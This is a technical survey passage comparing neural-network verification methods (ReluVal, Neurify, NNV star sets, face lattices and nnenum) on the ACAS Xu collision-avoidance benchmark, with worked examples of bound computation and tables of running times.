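*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains the bounds using a network with two inputs, a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

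Plain interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, which is too loose for a proof. An output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second.

ReluVal stores the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y instead of their limits. Both are positive throughout the box, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged, and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. ReluVal inserts the limits of x and y only after this simplification, which gives [6, 16]. This range is exact and proves the property without any splitting.

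ReluVal keeps two linear expressions for each neuron, one never above the neuron's true value and one never below it. It combines them from layer to layer by the same rule as interval arithmetic, swapping the two wherever a weight is negative. As long as every neuron is stable, the two expressions are the same and the bounds are exact.

At an unstable neuron, no single linear expression describes the output of the ReLU. ReluVal sets the lower expression to 0 and replaces the upper one with a constant, the largest value it can take in the box, unless the upper expression is positive throughout the box. This replacement discards how the neuron's value depends on the inputs, so the errors that ReluVal avoided in the example can return in later layers.

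*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates the effect with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). Since y − x can be anything from −1 to 1, the second neuron is unstable, and ReluVal replaces its output with the interval [0, 1]. ReluVal then bounds the network's output between x and x + 1, and therefore within [0, 2], although the true maximum is 1. Plain interval arithmetic also gives [0, 2].

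The bounds are quick to compute. In an ACAS Xu network, each expression has six coefficients, one for each of the five inputs and one for the constant, so carrying both expressions through all the layers takes about 150,000 multiplications. A processor core can do that in well under a millisecond, whereas Reluplex averaged 0.29 seconds per split.

### Choosing where to cut

If the bounds are too loose, ReluVal halves the range of one input and repeats the calculation for each half. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with plain intervals on the same small network. Halving the range of y gives output bounds of [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half. Together they cover [2, 20], which proves that the output never exceeds 20. Halving the range of x instead would give [1, 21], which is too loose to prove this.

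ReluVal scores each input by multiplying its gradient (how fast the output changes with that input) by the width of its range, then cuts the input with the highest score. In the example, the output x + 2y has gradient 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4. The scores are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would cut y.

The gradient of a real network depends on which neurons are active, so it varies within the box, and ReluVal computes a range for it. ReluVal works backwards from the output using interval arithmetic, applying the weights and multiplying by 1 at each active neuron, by 0 at each inactive one and by the interval [0, 1] at each unstable one. The score uses the largest gradient in the range.

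The same calculation can also remove one dimension from the problem. If the gradient for some input is positive everywhere in the box, or negative everywhere, the output is highest at one end of that input's range and lowest at the other, so ReluVal can check only the two ends. This works only when the property limits a single quantity, as property 1 does with one score.

When its bounds fail to prove that a box is safe, ReluVal runs the network on the box's midpoint, because the bounds can't show that the box contains a violation. If the output violates the property, the midpoint is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise ReluVal splits the box and continues.

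The gradient rule's weakness is that it measures how much the output changes rather than how much of the computed range is error. For example, when all neurons are stable, the bounds are already exact, so no cut can improve them, however large the gradient is. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) found gradient-based cuts inefficient in general. It proposed cutting the input that most affects the bounds of the unstable neurons, which needed far fewer cuts.

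*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classifies ReluVal as complete, but ReluVal, like interval arithmetic with input splitting, can fail to prove a limit that the network exactly reaches. For the network that computes the larger of x and y, it can prove any limit above 1 but not 1 itself, which the network reaches. This rarely matters for ACAS Xu, because two scores would have to become equal without crossing.

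### Threads and rounding

Different threads can work on different boxes, as in Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode. But some parts of the input region need far more cuts than others, and in early tests most threads sat idle while a few worked on the difficult parts. Starting a new thread for every box would have taken too long, so Wang and colleagues added a procedure that finds the parts of the search likely to go deepest and redistributes them among the threads.

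ReluVal uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, so it also has to guard against rounding errors. Suppose a neuron's true range is [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and the computer rounds both limits to 0. If the next weight is 1,000, the range should become [0.00001, 0.00002], but the program would compute [0, 0], which excludes the true value. To prevent this, ReluVal rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the ranges are slightly wider but always contain the true value.

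Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples to property 2 on two networks, where they state that the property holds. They attribute the errors to rounding. Katz and colleagues had reported one proof and 35 violations for the property, so at least one of those violations must be wrong if Wang and colleagues are right.

### What each part of ReluVal contributed

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of three components. Depth in the table below is the number of successive cuts from the original box to one that ReluVal can settle.

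| Component | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expressions instead of plain intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the cut by gradient and width | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

A 99.99% reduction cuts the running time to about one ten-thousandth, a 96.04% reduction cuts it by a factor of 25, and a 16.91% reduction cuts it by a factor of 1.2. The large reductions in time come from much smaller reductions in depth, because each additional level can double the number of boxes. If every branch were 30 cuts deep, there would be about a billion boxes. With 15 cuts, there would be 32,768.

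These factors should not be multiplied. The table's caption gives plain interval analysis as the baseline for all three components, but the text compares the gradient rule with cutting the inputs in turn, and gives 96.04% as the maximum saving, not the average. Wang and colleagues also report that linear expressions reduce the error by 85.67%, but that figure is for the width of the output bounds, not time. Even so, the table leaves little doubt that the better bounds mattered most.

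### Five inputs and 784

Wang and colleagues prove that cutting every input range into N equal pieces limits the error to 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that depends on the network. With d inputs, this produces Nᵈ boxes. Cutting each range in half therefore produces only 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

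A good rule for choosing cuts avoids most of these boxes, but each cut also achieves less when there are many inputs. If a neuron adds up all the inputs with equal weights, and the inputs have equally wide ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 10% with five inputs but by only 0.06% with 784. A change that small makes hardly any unstable neurons stable.

When a network has few inputs, splitting one input's range can stabilise many neurons at once. On small control networks, input splitting needed fewer steps than ReLU splitting in *PREMAP* (2024), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output. This was mainly because a ReLU split deals with only one unstable neuron at a time. On ACAS Xu, the method in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) could remove only 4.2% of the neurons over the whole input domain without changing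 the network's results. After it had halved each of the five input ranges three times, which gives 32,768 boxes, it could remove 82.5% within a box. Most of these neurons had a ReLU that stayed in one state throughout the box.

Computing symbolic bounds through the same hidden layers also takes about 130 times as many multiplications, because an expression in 784 inputs has 785 coefficients instead of six.

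On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved that 956 of 1,000 images kept their classification when every pixel could change by up to 1. It proved 721 for changes of up to 2, and the share dropped quickly for larger changes. Marabou also had difficulty with MNIST when it split the inputs. In the 2020 tests by Wu and colleagues, it proved only 78 of 300 instances within the time limit this way on eight cores, compared with 181 when it split on ReLUs on eight cores and 140 with its ordinary search on one core.

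### Neurify's tighter bounds

ReluVal loses the most information at unstable neurons, and this is where Neurify improves on it. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep a linear expression even when a neuron is unstable. Let Eq be the expression for the neuron's input, and let l < 0 and u > 0 be its lowest and highest values in the box. Neurify then uses

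u/(u − l) · Eq ≤ ReLU(Eq) ≤ u/(u − l) · (Eq − l).

The two limits are parallel lines. The upper one is the top side of the triangle that DeepSoI uses, and the lower one passes through the bend at 0. Other groups published similar bounds in the same year, including the CROWN bounds that later GPU verifiers build on.

Both lines have a maximum error of −lu/(u − l). For the upper line, this occurs at Eq = 0, where the ReLU is 0. No other upper line has a smaller maximum error, because it must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it is at least as high in between. ReluVal's constant upper limit has a maximum error of u.

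With u = 1, the maximum error falls from 1 to 0.5 when l = −1, to 0.09 when l = −0.1, and only to 0.9 when l = −9. The error therefore falls by a larger proportion when a neuron is active over more of its input range. Neurify's bounds have a smaller maximum error but are not better at every point, because its lower line dips below 0 for negative inputs, where ReluVal's limit of 0 is exact.

In the network that computes the larger of x and y, Neurify limits the second neuron to between (y − x)/2 and (y − x + 1)/2. Adding x gives an output between (x + y)/2 and (x + y + 1)/2. The output therefore lies in [0, 1.5], compared with [0, 2] in ReluVal. Part of the error cancels because the neuron's limits still depend on x.

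In deeper layers the lower and upper expressions differ, and Neurify relaxes each according to its own range. Suppose the lower expression runs from −3 to 1 and the upper one from −1 to 2. Using the combined range [−3, 2] for both would allow an error of up to 1.2. Using separate ranges reduces this to 0.75 for the lower expression and 0.67 for the upper one. Small reductions like these add up because errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

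According to Wang and colleagues, the relaxation removes on average 59.64% more of the error in the bounds than ReluVal's method. In their tests on three MNIST networks, the average width of the output ranges fell by about half, from 112 to 52, from 230 to 102 and from 1,271 to 624. They report these as improvements of 104% to 126%, which is how much wider the old ranges were than the new ones. It isn't clear whether the old ranges came from plain intervals or from ReluVal's expressions, since the paper labels them naive interval arithmetic but cites ReluVal.

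### Splitting neurons with a linear program

Neurify's second technique, directed constraint refinement, replaces input splitting on networks with many inputs. Among the neurons that are still unstable after the relaxation, Neurify splits on the one with the largest gradient, since its error probably affects the output most. Neither of the two cases then needs a relaxation for that neuron.

For each case, Neurify gives an LP solver the limits on the inputs, the condition on the split neuron and the condition for a violation. These are all linear in the network's inputs, so the LP has no variables for hidden neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, it would have five variables, compared with 610 in Reluplex.

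If the constraints contradict each other in both cases, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution, Neurify runs the network on it, because the solution may exist only in the relaxed problem. If the output violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, Neurify splits another neuron. Splitting all n unstable neurons produces at most 2ⁿ cases, none of which contains a relaxation.

Wang and colleagues tested the refinement on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images and eight limits on how far a pixel could change. Adding it settled 18.88 more images per limit on average. Timeouts fell from 58 to 12 at a limit of 5 pixel units, but only from 100 to 90 at a limit of 10. They also compared three verifiers on smaller MNIST networks. Giving ReluVal the new relaxation settled 15% more cases on average, and replacing input splitting with the refinement settled up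 to 65% more. They did not run either test on ACAS Xu.

### Which splitting did Neurify use on ACAS Xu?

Published descriptions differ on whether Neurify splits neurons or the input region when it verifies ACAS Xu. The supplement to the Neurify paper plots running time against the depth of the refinement search for 37 ACAS Xu instances, which suggests that the program split neurons. Liu and colleagues also say that Neurify splits on neuron states, and they mention no exception for ACAS Xu. But Wu and colleagues, who ran the program, say that it handles ACAS Xu by repeatedly dividing the input region and testing sample points, and that it uses LP solvers only for other networks.

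The account by Wu and colleagues deserves more weight, because it refers specifically to these networks and comes from people who had worked with the code. It also fits the main text of the Neurify paper, which credits the new relaxation for the speedup on ACAS Xu and doesn't mention the refinement there. If Wu and colleagues are correct, ReluVal and Neurify both used input splitting on this benchmark, and Neurify was faster mainly because of its tighter bounds.

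Hjort and Rezine give a reason to prefer plain input splitting here. Their verifier, DCut, cuts the input region along the surface where a chosen unstable neuron switches between active and inactive. An LP solver then finds a new, rotated box with one side parallel to the cut. In the network that computes the larger of x and y, one cut along x = y is enough to prove the limit of exactly 1.

On ACAS Xu, DCut examined fewer regions than ReluVal in 93.5% of the instances. For one instance of property 1, it needed 17,532 regions and ReluVal needed 621,592. For one instance of property 3, it needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000. Some of this reduction may come from Neurify's relaxation, which DCut uses to compute bounds. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, because each cut requires solving LPs, and ReluVal can bound many boxes in the time that takes.

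### The times by property

The table below combines the results of both papers by Wang and colleagues, with total times in seconds. The researchers added properties 11 to 15, which aren't part of the usual set of 186 instances.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | Reluplex ÷ ReluVal | ReluVal ÷ Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 | >30 | 31.8 |
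| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 1.05 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 | 1.8 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 54.6 | 31 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21.4 | 107 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 4,729 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 | >9 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 1,069 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 2,165 | 9.4 |
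| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 27.9 | 0.6 | 158 | 45.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 24,580 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | 38.1 | >1,166 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | 22.9 | >598 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 91.7 | 36 | 9.6 |

The speedup varies so much between properties that a headline figure, such as 200 times for ReluVal or 5,000 times for Neurify, is a poor guide to any particular one. On property 6, the time falls from 61 hours with Reluplex to 47 seconds with ReluVal and 1.5 seconds with Neurify. On property 2, ReluVal is only 5% faster than Reluplex, and Neurify still takes more than four and a half hours, which is 86% of its total time on properties 1 to 10.

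Reluplex's time on property 8 is 43,200.01 seconds, almost exactly 12 hours, so it is probably a timeout, though the table doesn't mark it as one. Neurify's time on property 2 may include two additional networks, because Wang and colleagues count 178 settled instances for Neurify and the networks in the table add up to 176. Both papers list the same times for Reluplex and ReluVal, so Neurify's times evidently come from later runs. Reluplex examined one branch at a time. The ReluVal paper gives eight cores in its abstract but 16 in its description of the set-up, and the Neurify paper specifies a server with eight cores.

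An independent test supports the result for property 1. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) ran the published code of Neurify and Marabou on all 45 networks. Neurify settled every one, and Marabou timed out on 13.

### When input splitting pays

A larger input region does not always take longer to verify. Property 6's region has about 1,760 times the volume of property 9's, yet ReluVal settled property 6 about 340 times faster. Property 6 concerns an intruder at least 12,000 feet away, for which the network must advise clear of conflict. In most of that region, clear of conflict probably has the lowest score by a wide margin, so even rough bounds can settle large boxes.

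Property 9 requires a strong left turn for an intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away. If another advice has nearly the same score somewhere in this region, ReluVal has to keep splitting the region until the error is smaller than the difference between the scores. But the two properties apply to different networks, so the small difference in scores may not be the only cause.

Properties 5 and 11 allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same network and input box. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest of the five scores, while property 11 only requires it to score lower than clear of conflict. ReluVal took 217 seconds on property 5 and 28 on property 11, and Neurify took 21.4 and 0.6. Only the output condition differs, so the extra time must be due to how close strong right's score is to the other three.

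ReluVal also tends to finish sooner when fewer inputs vary. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 restrict one of the angles to a range of 0.01 radians or less, and property 4 fixes it. ReluVal then rarely needs to split that input's range, so the search is close to four-dimensional. Property 9 was still slow, though, so a narrow range doesn't guarantee a short run.

ReluVal took much longer on property 2 than on property 1, averaging 3,448 seconds per network compared with 325. The two properties have the same input region, but Katz and colleagues had found property 2 violated on nearly every network they tested. To find a violation, ReluVal has to cut the region until the midpoint of some box happens to be a counterexample, and its choice of cuts doesn't steer it towards one. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute Neurify's success on violated instances partly to lucky guesses.

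The counterexamples may also be rare. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known gradient-based attack on 40 ACAS Xu instances that have counterexamples. It found counterexamples for 6 with 10 random starting points and for 24 with 50, while ReluVal found them for all 40. (Gradient searches have improved since then, and SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations in the 2026 competition.) On property 8, which is also violated, ReluVal took only 40 seconds and Neurify 33. Tighter bounds hardly helped there, presumably because both programs soon tested a midpoint that violated the property.

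Across all the benchmarks of Wu and colleagues, including the image networks, Neurify solved many instances very quickly but hardly any after 1,500 seconds. They suggest that its eager splitting makes the number of regions grow exponentially. Later verifiers of this type have therefore tried to compute tighter bounds for each box. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) still splits the inputs, but it also introduces new variables for some of the unstable neurons to track how later layers depend on them. On the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, its verifier was considerably faster than nnenum, which is built on star sets.

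## How can enumerating every linear piece of a network be fast?

Enumeration can be fast because nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur for inputs in the region being checked. Some verifiers go through every combination that does occur, called a path. The network is linear along each path, so a verifier can compute the exact set of outputs and check whether it overlaps the unsafe set. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Bak, Tran and colleagues used this method to settle all 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 on a laptop, each in at most seven minutes. Their verifier, nnenum, needs only about a millisecond per path.

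### Passing a set through the network

nnenum represents sets of neuron values as star sets, which Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, had applied to ReLU networks a year earlier. A star set has three parts: a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are called generators, and a polytope P, which is a region bounded by linear constraints. It contains every point

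z = c + Gα, with α in P.

At the start, c is 0, G is the identity matrix and P is the input box, so α is the network's input. As the set moves through the layers, z becomes the values of the current layer's neurons, while α remains the input that produced them. In an ACAS Xu network, α has five components even in the hidden layers, where z has 50.

The verifier can pass a star through linear layers and ReLUs without adding any error. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes the centre c to Wc + b and the generators G to WG, and leaves P unchanged. At a ReLU, the verifier checks whether the neuron can be positive, negative or both. If the neuron is always active, the set stays the same. If it is always inactive, the verifier sets the neuron's row in c and G to zero. If both are possible, the verifier splits the star in two, with the neuron at least 0 in one part and at most 0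 in the other. The neuron's value is a linear function of α, so each condition adds one linear constraint to P, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) proves.

In the earlier network, which computes the larger of x and y as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), the star starts with α₁ = x, α₂ = y and P as the unit square. The first layer changes the rows of G to (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the inputs of the two neurons are α₁ and α₂ − α₁. The first input is never negative, but the second ranges from −1 to 1, so the star splits.

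| | Second neuron active | Second neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint added to P | α₂ ≥ α₁ | α₂ ≤ α₁ |
| Rows of G after the ReLUs | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Output | α₁ + (α₂ − α₁) = α₂ | α₁ |
| Range of the output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

This proves that the output never exceeds 1. On the same square, ReluVal's bounds allow outputs up to 2 and Neurify's allow up to 1.5. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the verifier would add the constraint "output above 0.9" to both polytopes and check whether any points remain. Some do, and they make up the full set of inputs that violate the property, whereas most verifiers return only one counterexample.

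Older enumeration methods stored the polytope of neuron values directly, as a list of its boundaries or corners. Some steps need the boundaries and others the corners, and converting between the two is slow. When Tran and colleagues tested their toolbox NNV on ACAS Xu, they left its polyhedron method out of the comparison because it timed out on most networks.

### How many paths occur

When a network has few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive neurons in the first hidden layer can't occur, and later layers add far fewer combinations than they could. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) count the combinations in two small networks with two inputs in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*. In the network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, only 91 of about a million possible combinations occur in the input square. The other network has hidden layers of 10 and 5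 neurons. Its first layer divides the square into 20 regions, and the second layer raises the number only to 41, because many of the second layer's neurons don't switch anywhere inside a given region.

nnenum found 484,555 paths for property 2 on network 4-2, one of the hardest of the 180 instances, and 338,600 for property 9. (The digits in a network's name stand for the previous advice and the time until loss of vertical separation, in that order.) Both counts are well below the 2,369,936 pieces that the first hidden layer alone could produce, presumably because many of the surfaces where neurons switch don't pass through the input box. A larger box can contain far more paths. On property 7, which leaves all five inputs unrestricted, nnenum went through hundreds of millions before it found a violation.

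Enumeration can be faster even when it involves more cases. A search that ends in 338,600 paths has made 338,599 splits, while Reluplex needed only 227,002 to prove property 9. But Reluplex took 99,634 seconds and nnenum took 88. Some of that difference comes from nnenum's newer computer and 12 threads. Much of the rest probably comes from the time each case takes, because Reluplex works on a tableau with hundreds of variables, while nnenum's LPs have five.

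### NNV's exact and approximate modes

The star method in NNV has an exact mode, which splits as described above, and an approximate mode, which keeps a single star and replaces each unstable ReLU with the triangle that DeepSoI also uses. Each triangle adds one variable and three constraints to the polytope, so a star for an ACAS Xu network can grow from 5 variables to 305.

Tran and colleagues ran both modes on four cores, along with ReluVal and a method based on zonotopes. A zonotope is a star set whose polytope is a box. It can't store the slanted constraints that a split or a triangle requires, so the method relaxes each unstable ReLU to a parallelogram, which adds more error than a triangle would.

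| Method | Property 3: time (s) | Networks settled | Property 4: time (s) | Networks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, exact star | 1,371 | 45 | 470 | 45 |
| NNV, approximate star | 52 | 29 | 19 | 32 |
| NNV, zonotope | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 45 | 27 | 45 |

Each property holds on 42 networks, but the approximate star method failed to prove property 3 on 13 of them and property 4 on 10. The exact mode proved both properties on all 42, but ReluVal was 3 times faster on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. On this evidence, path enumeration had no advantage over input splitting.

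The approximate mode is also less useful than its short times suggest, because it mostly succeeds where exact enumeration is already quick. Bak and his co-authors proved 68 of the 180 instances with it. On those instances, it saved at most 1.9 seconds over nnenum's exact method, reducing the time for one instance from 3.1 seconds to 1.2. Tighter relaxations can prove more. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes ReLUs with quadratic constraints, computes its bounds in a single pass, and proves properties 1, 3 and 4 on all the networks to which they apply.

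### Checking corners instead of solving LPs

A star-based verifier spends much of its time solving LPs to determine which neurons are unstable. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) avoids these LPs by storing the corners of every polytope. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest and highest values at corners, so the program only has to compute the neuron's input there. If no two corners give inputs of opposite sign, the neuron is stable.

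If the signs differ, the program has to cut the polytope and find the corners of both parts. It uses the face lattice, which records all the corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces and which ones contain which. Every edge between a positive and a negative corner gets a new corner where the neuron is 0. Every larger face that contains such an edge gets a new face with one dimension less. For example, a plane that separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three cuts 3 edges and 3 triangular faces. This creates 3 new corners and 3 new edges, which enclose a new triangle. Linear layers only move the corners, so the lattice remains valid.

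This works because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners and 242 faces of all dimensions, including the corners but not the box itself. A 784-dimensional box would have 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

On eight processors, the method checked all 45 networks in 511 seconds for property 3 and 296 seconds for property 4. It took 31,312 seconds for property 1 but only 255 for property 2. Properties 1 and 2 share an input box, and Yang and colleagues point out that the method can reuse the output sets, so the 255 seconds probably cover only the final check. In the same tests, ReluVal took 467 seconds for property 1 and 28,019 for property 2. The combined times for these two properties are close, at about 31,600 seconds for face lattices and 28,500 for ReluVal. ReluVal was slower on property 3, at 759 seconds, and faster on property 4, at 56.

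The comparison with NNV is harder to interpret because the reported times for its exact mode on property 3 differ. Yang and colleagues report 7,457 seconds, compared with 1,371 seconds in the NNV paper, even though they used the same processor model and allowed more parallel processes. Face lattices are about 15 times faster than NNV by the first figure and less than 3 times faster by the second. Tran and colleagues say they had reduced the number of LPs since the 2019 version, so Yang and colleagues may have tested the older one.

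### From 90 instances to 180

Bak and his co-authors kept the star method and looked for ways to reduce the computation for each path. They added one change at a time and ran every version on the 180 instances, with a ten-minute limit per instance. The laptop had six physical cores and could run 12 threads, but only the last version used more than one. The table shows how many instances each version settled and its times, in seconds, on three of them.

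| Version | Instances settled | Property 1, network 1-1 (holds) | Property 3, network 3-2 (holds) | Property 2, network 2-7 (violated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | >600 | 578 | >600 |
| Depth-first search | 124 | >600 | 537 | 506 |
| Bounds directly from LPs | 131 | 399 | 226 | 250 |
| Tracked sample point | 147 | 166 | 117 | 85 |
| Zonotope filter | 147 | 159 | 53 | 96 |
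| Early bounds | 152 | 129 | 40 | 78 |
| Zonotope contraction | 166 | 50 | 36 | 30 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 8 | 0.9 |

**Depth-first search.** The original star method takes all the sets through one layer before starting the next, which is close to a breadth-first search, so it reaches the outputs only near the end. A depth-first search follows one path to the output and checks it before going back for the next. It examines the same sets in a different order, so the answer can't change. Proofs took about as long as before because they have to cover every path. All 34 additional instances were violations of property 2. For the violations of properties 3 and 4, the time fell from 4–8 seconds to less than 1 second.

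To check whether a neuron was unstable, the first version made two copies of the star, required the neuron to be at least 0 in one and at most 0 in the other, and used LPs to check whether either copy was empty. The next version used LPs to minimise and maximise the neuron's value over the original star. This gives the same answer, since a neuron can be negative exactly when its minimum is negative, and avoiding the copies roughly halved the times. The 2019 star paper had recommended this method without measuring its effect.

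*Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) reports that LPs took up most of the running time after that change. The program needs only the signs a neuron can take, not both of its limits. nnenum therefore carries one concrete point along with each star and applies every layer to it. If the neuron is positive at that point, the program solves one LP, for the minimum, instead of two. If the minimum is at least 0, the neuron is always active. If it is negative, the neuron is unstable, because it is positive at the sample point. If the value at the sample point is exactly 0, the program solves both LPs. After a split, one part keeps the old sample point, and the other takes the point at which the LP found the opposite sign.

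Many neurons are so clearly stable that a rough bound can prove it, so nnenum first filters them with a zonotope that contains the star. The zonotope has the same centre and generators as the star, but a box replaces the polytope that constrains the coefficients α. Interval arithmetic on α gives the exact minimum over the box without an LP. If the neuron is positive throughout the zonotope, it is also positive throughout the star. If the zonotope's bounds don't settle the neuron's sign, nnenum falls back on the sample point and an LP.

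This filter solved no additional instances, but it more than halved the time for property 3 on network 3-2. It made almost no difference on property 1. When a star splits, nnenum adds the new constraint only to the star, so the zonotope covers the original input box even after dozens of splits. It still contains the star, but for a large box it is too loose to prove much.

**Early bounds.** Before this change, the program checked each neuron just before processing it. If neuron 40 of a layer is always active, and splits on three earlier neurons have produced eight sets, the program checks neuron 40 eight times. If it instead checks the whole layer before the first split, it checks neuron 40 only once, because a neuron that is stable on a set is also stable on every part of it. However, it has to check the unstable neurons again after each split. On the three instances in the table, the change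 reduced the time by 19% to 25%.

**Zonotope contraction.** The last change to the algorithm reduces the zonotope's excess size. After a split, nnenum shrinks the box as far as the new constraint allows. For example, if α₁ and α₂ both lie between 0 and 1 and the new constraint is α₂ ≥ α₁ + 0.5, then α₁ can be at most 0.5 and α₂ must be at least 0.5, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. This removes only points that break the constraint, so the zonotope still contains the star.

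Bak and his co-authors tried two versions of contraction. One uses LPs to find the smallest box around the polytope, which takes ten LPs when there are five inputs. The other considers only the latest constraint and needs no LP, but it can miss contractions that follow from several constraints together. For example, in the unit square, neither α₂ ≤ α₁ + 0.4 nor α₂ ≤ 1.4 − α₁ alone lowers the upper limit of 1 on α₂, but together they lower it to 0.9. The less precise version still settled 166 instances, compared with 157 for the other, because it needs much less computation. Contraction helped most on property 1, where the filter had been least effective.

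**Twelve threads.** In the parallel version, each thread works through its own list of sets, and busy threads pass some of theirs on when another runs out. The threads examine the same sets as a single thread would, again in a different order. The 14 instances still missing were all proofs of property 1, and the slowest of them took 408 seconds. The two proofs in the table became 4.5 and 5 times faster, which is plausible for six physical cores. The violation became 33 times faster, which extra cores alone can't explain. One of the threads presumably happened to start near a counterexample. (A rented server with 96 threads enumerated the 484,555 paths of the hard instance in about 15 seconds, compared with 655 seconds for one thread on the laptop.)

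On network 3-2, the changes made the proof of property 3 about 16 times faster before any parallel processing, and every version explored the same paths. These correctness arguments depend on the LP solver's answers being right, but nnenum uses GLPK with floating-point numbers and, unlike ReluVal, does not account for rounding errors. Bak and his co-authors also acknowledge that they may have overfitted their changes to ACAS Xu, since they chose between the options using the same 180 instances on which they reported results.

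### nnenum against Neurify, Marabou and NNV

The same laptop also ran three other programs with the ten-minute limit. Neurify settled 173 of the 180 instances, and Marabou in divide-and-conquer mode settled 112. NNV's exact mode settled all 90 instances of properties 3 and 4 but none of properties 1 and 2. No two programs gave contradictory results.

On property 1, Neurify was faster than nnenum on every network. Its times for the 45 networks add up to about 280 seconds, compared with about 4,700 for nnenum. Property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500, and on network 1-1 the score never reaches 1. Very loose bounds are enough to prove the property there, but nnenum still goes through every path.

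Properties 1 and 2 both hold on six networks, which show how much each program's time depends on the requirement for the outputs.

| Network | nnenum, property 1 (s) | nnenum, property 2 (s) | Neurify, property 1 (s) | Neurify, property 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1-7 | 17 | 17 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1-8 | 27 | 27 | 0.1 | 23 |
| 1-9 | 29 | 29 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 3-3 | 84 | 83 | 1 | >600 |
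| 4-2 | 124 | 125 | 3 | >600 |

nnenum took practically the same time for both properties, because the shared input box produces the same paths. Neurify became at least six times slower when the network's scores came closer to violating the property, and on two networks it didn't finish.

On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster whenever a run took more than about two seconds. For property 3 on network 3-6, for instance, Neurify took 151 seconds and nnenum took 1. Neurify also failed to find five violations of property 2 within ten minutes, while nnenum found each in 24 seconds or less. On easier instances, much of nnenum's time is spent starting Python and the program, which takes about 0.6 seconds. Neurify, which is written in C++, can settle 80 instances in that time.

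Neither program was consistently faster on the remaining properties. In the table below, property 6 is the sum of its two boxes.

| Property | Answer | nnenum (s) | Neurify (s) | NNV, exact (s) | Marabou (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Holds | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6 | Holds | 143 | 4 | 13,842 | 30,180 |
| 7 | Violated | 5,948 | 804 | No result | No result |
| 8 | Violated | 0.7 | 64 | No result | No result |
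| 9 | Holds | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | Holds | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

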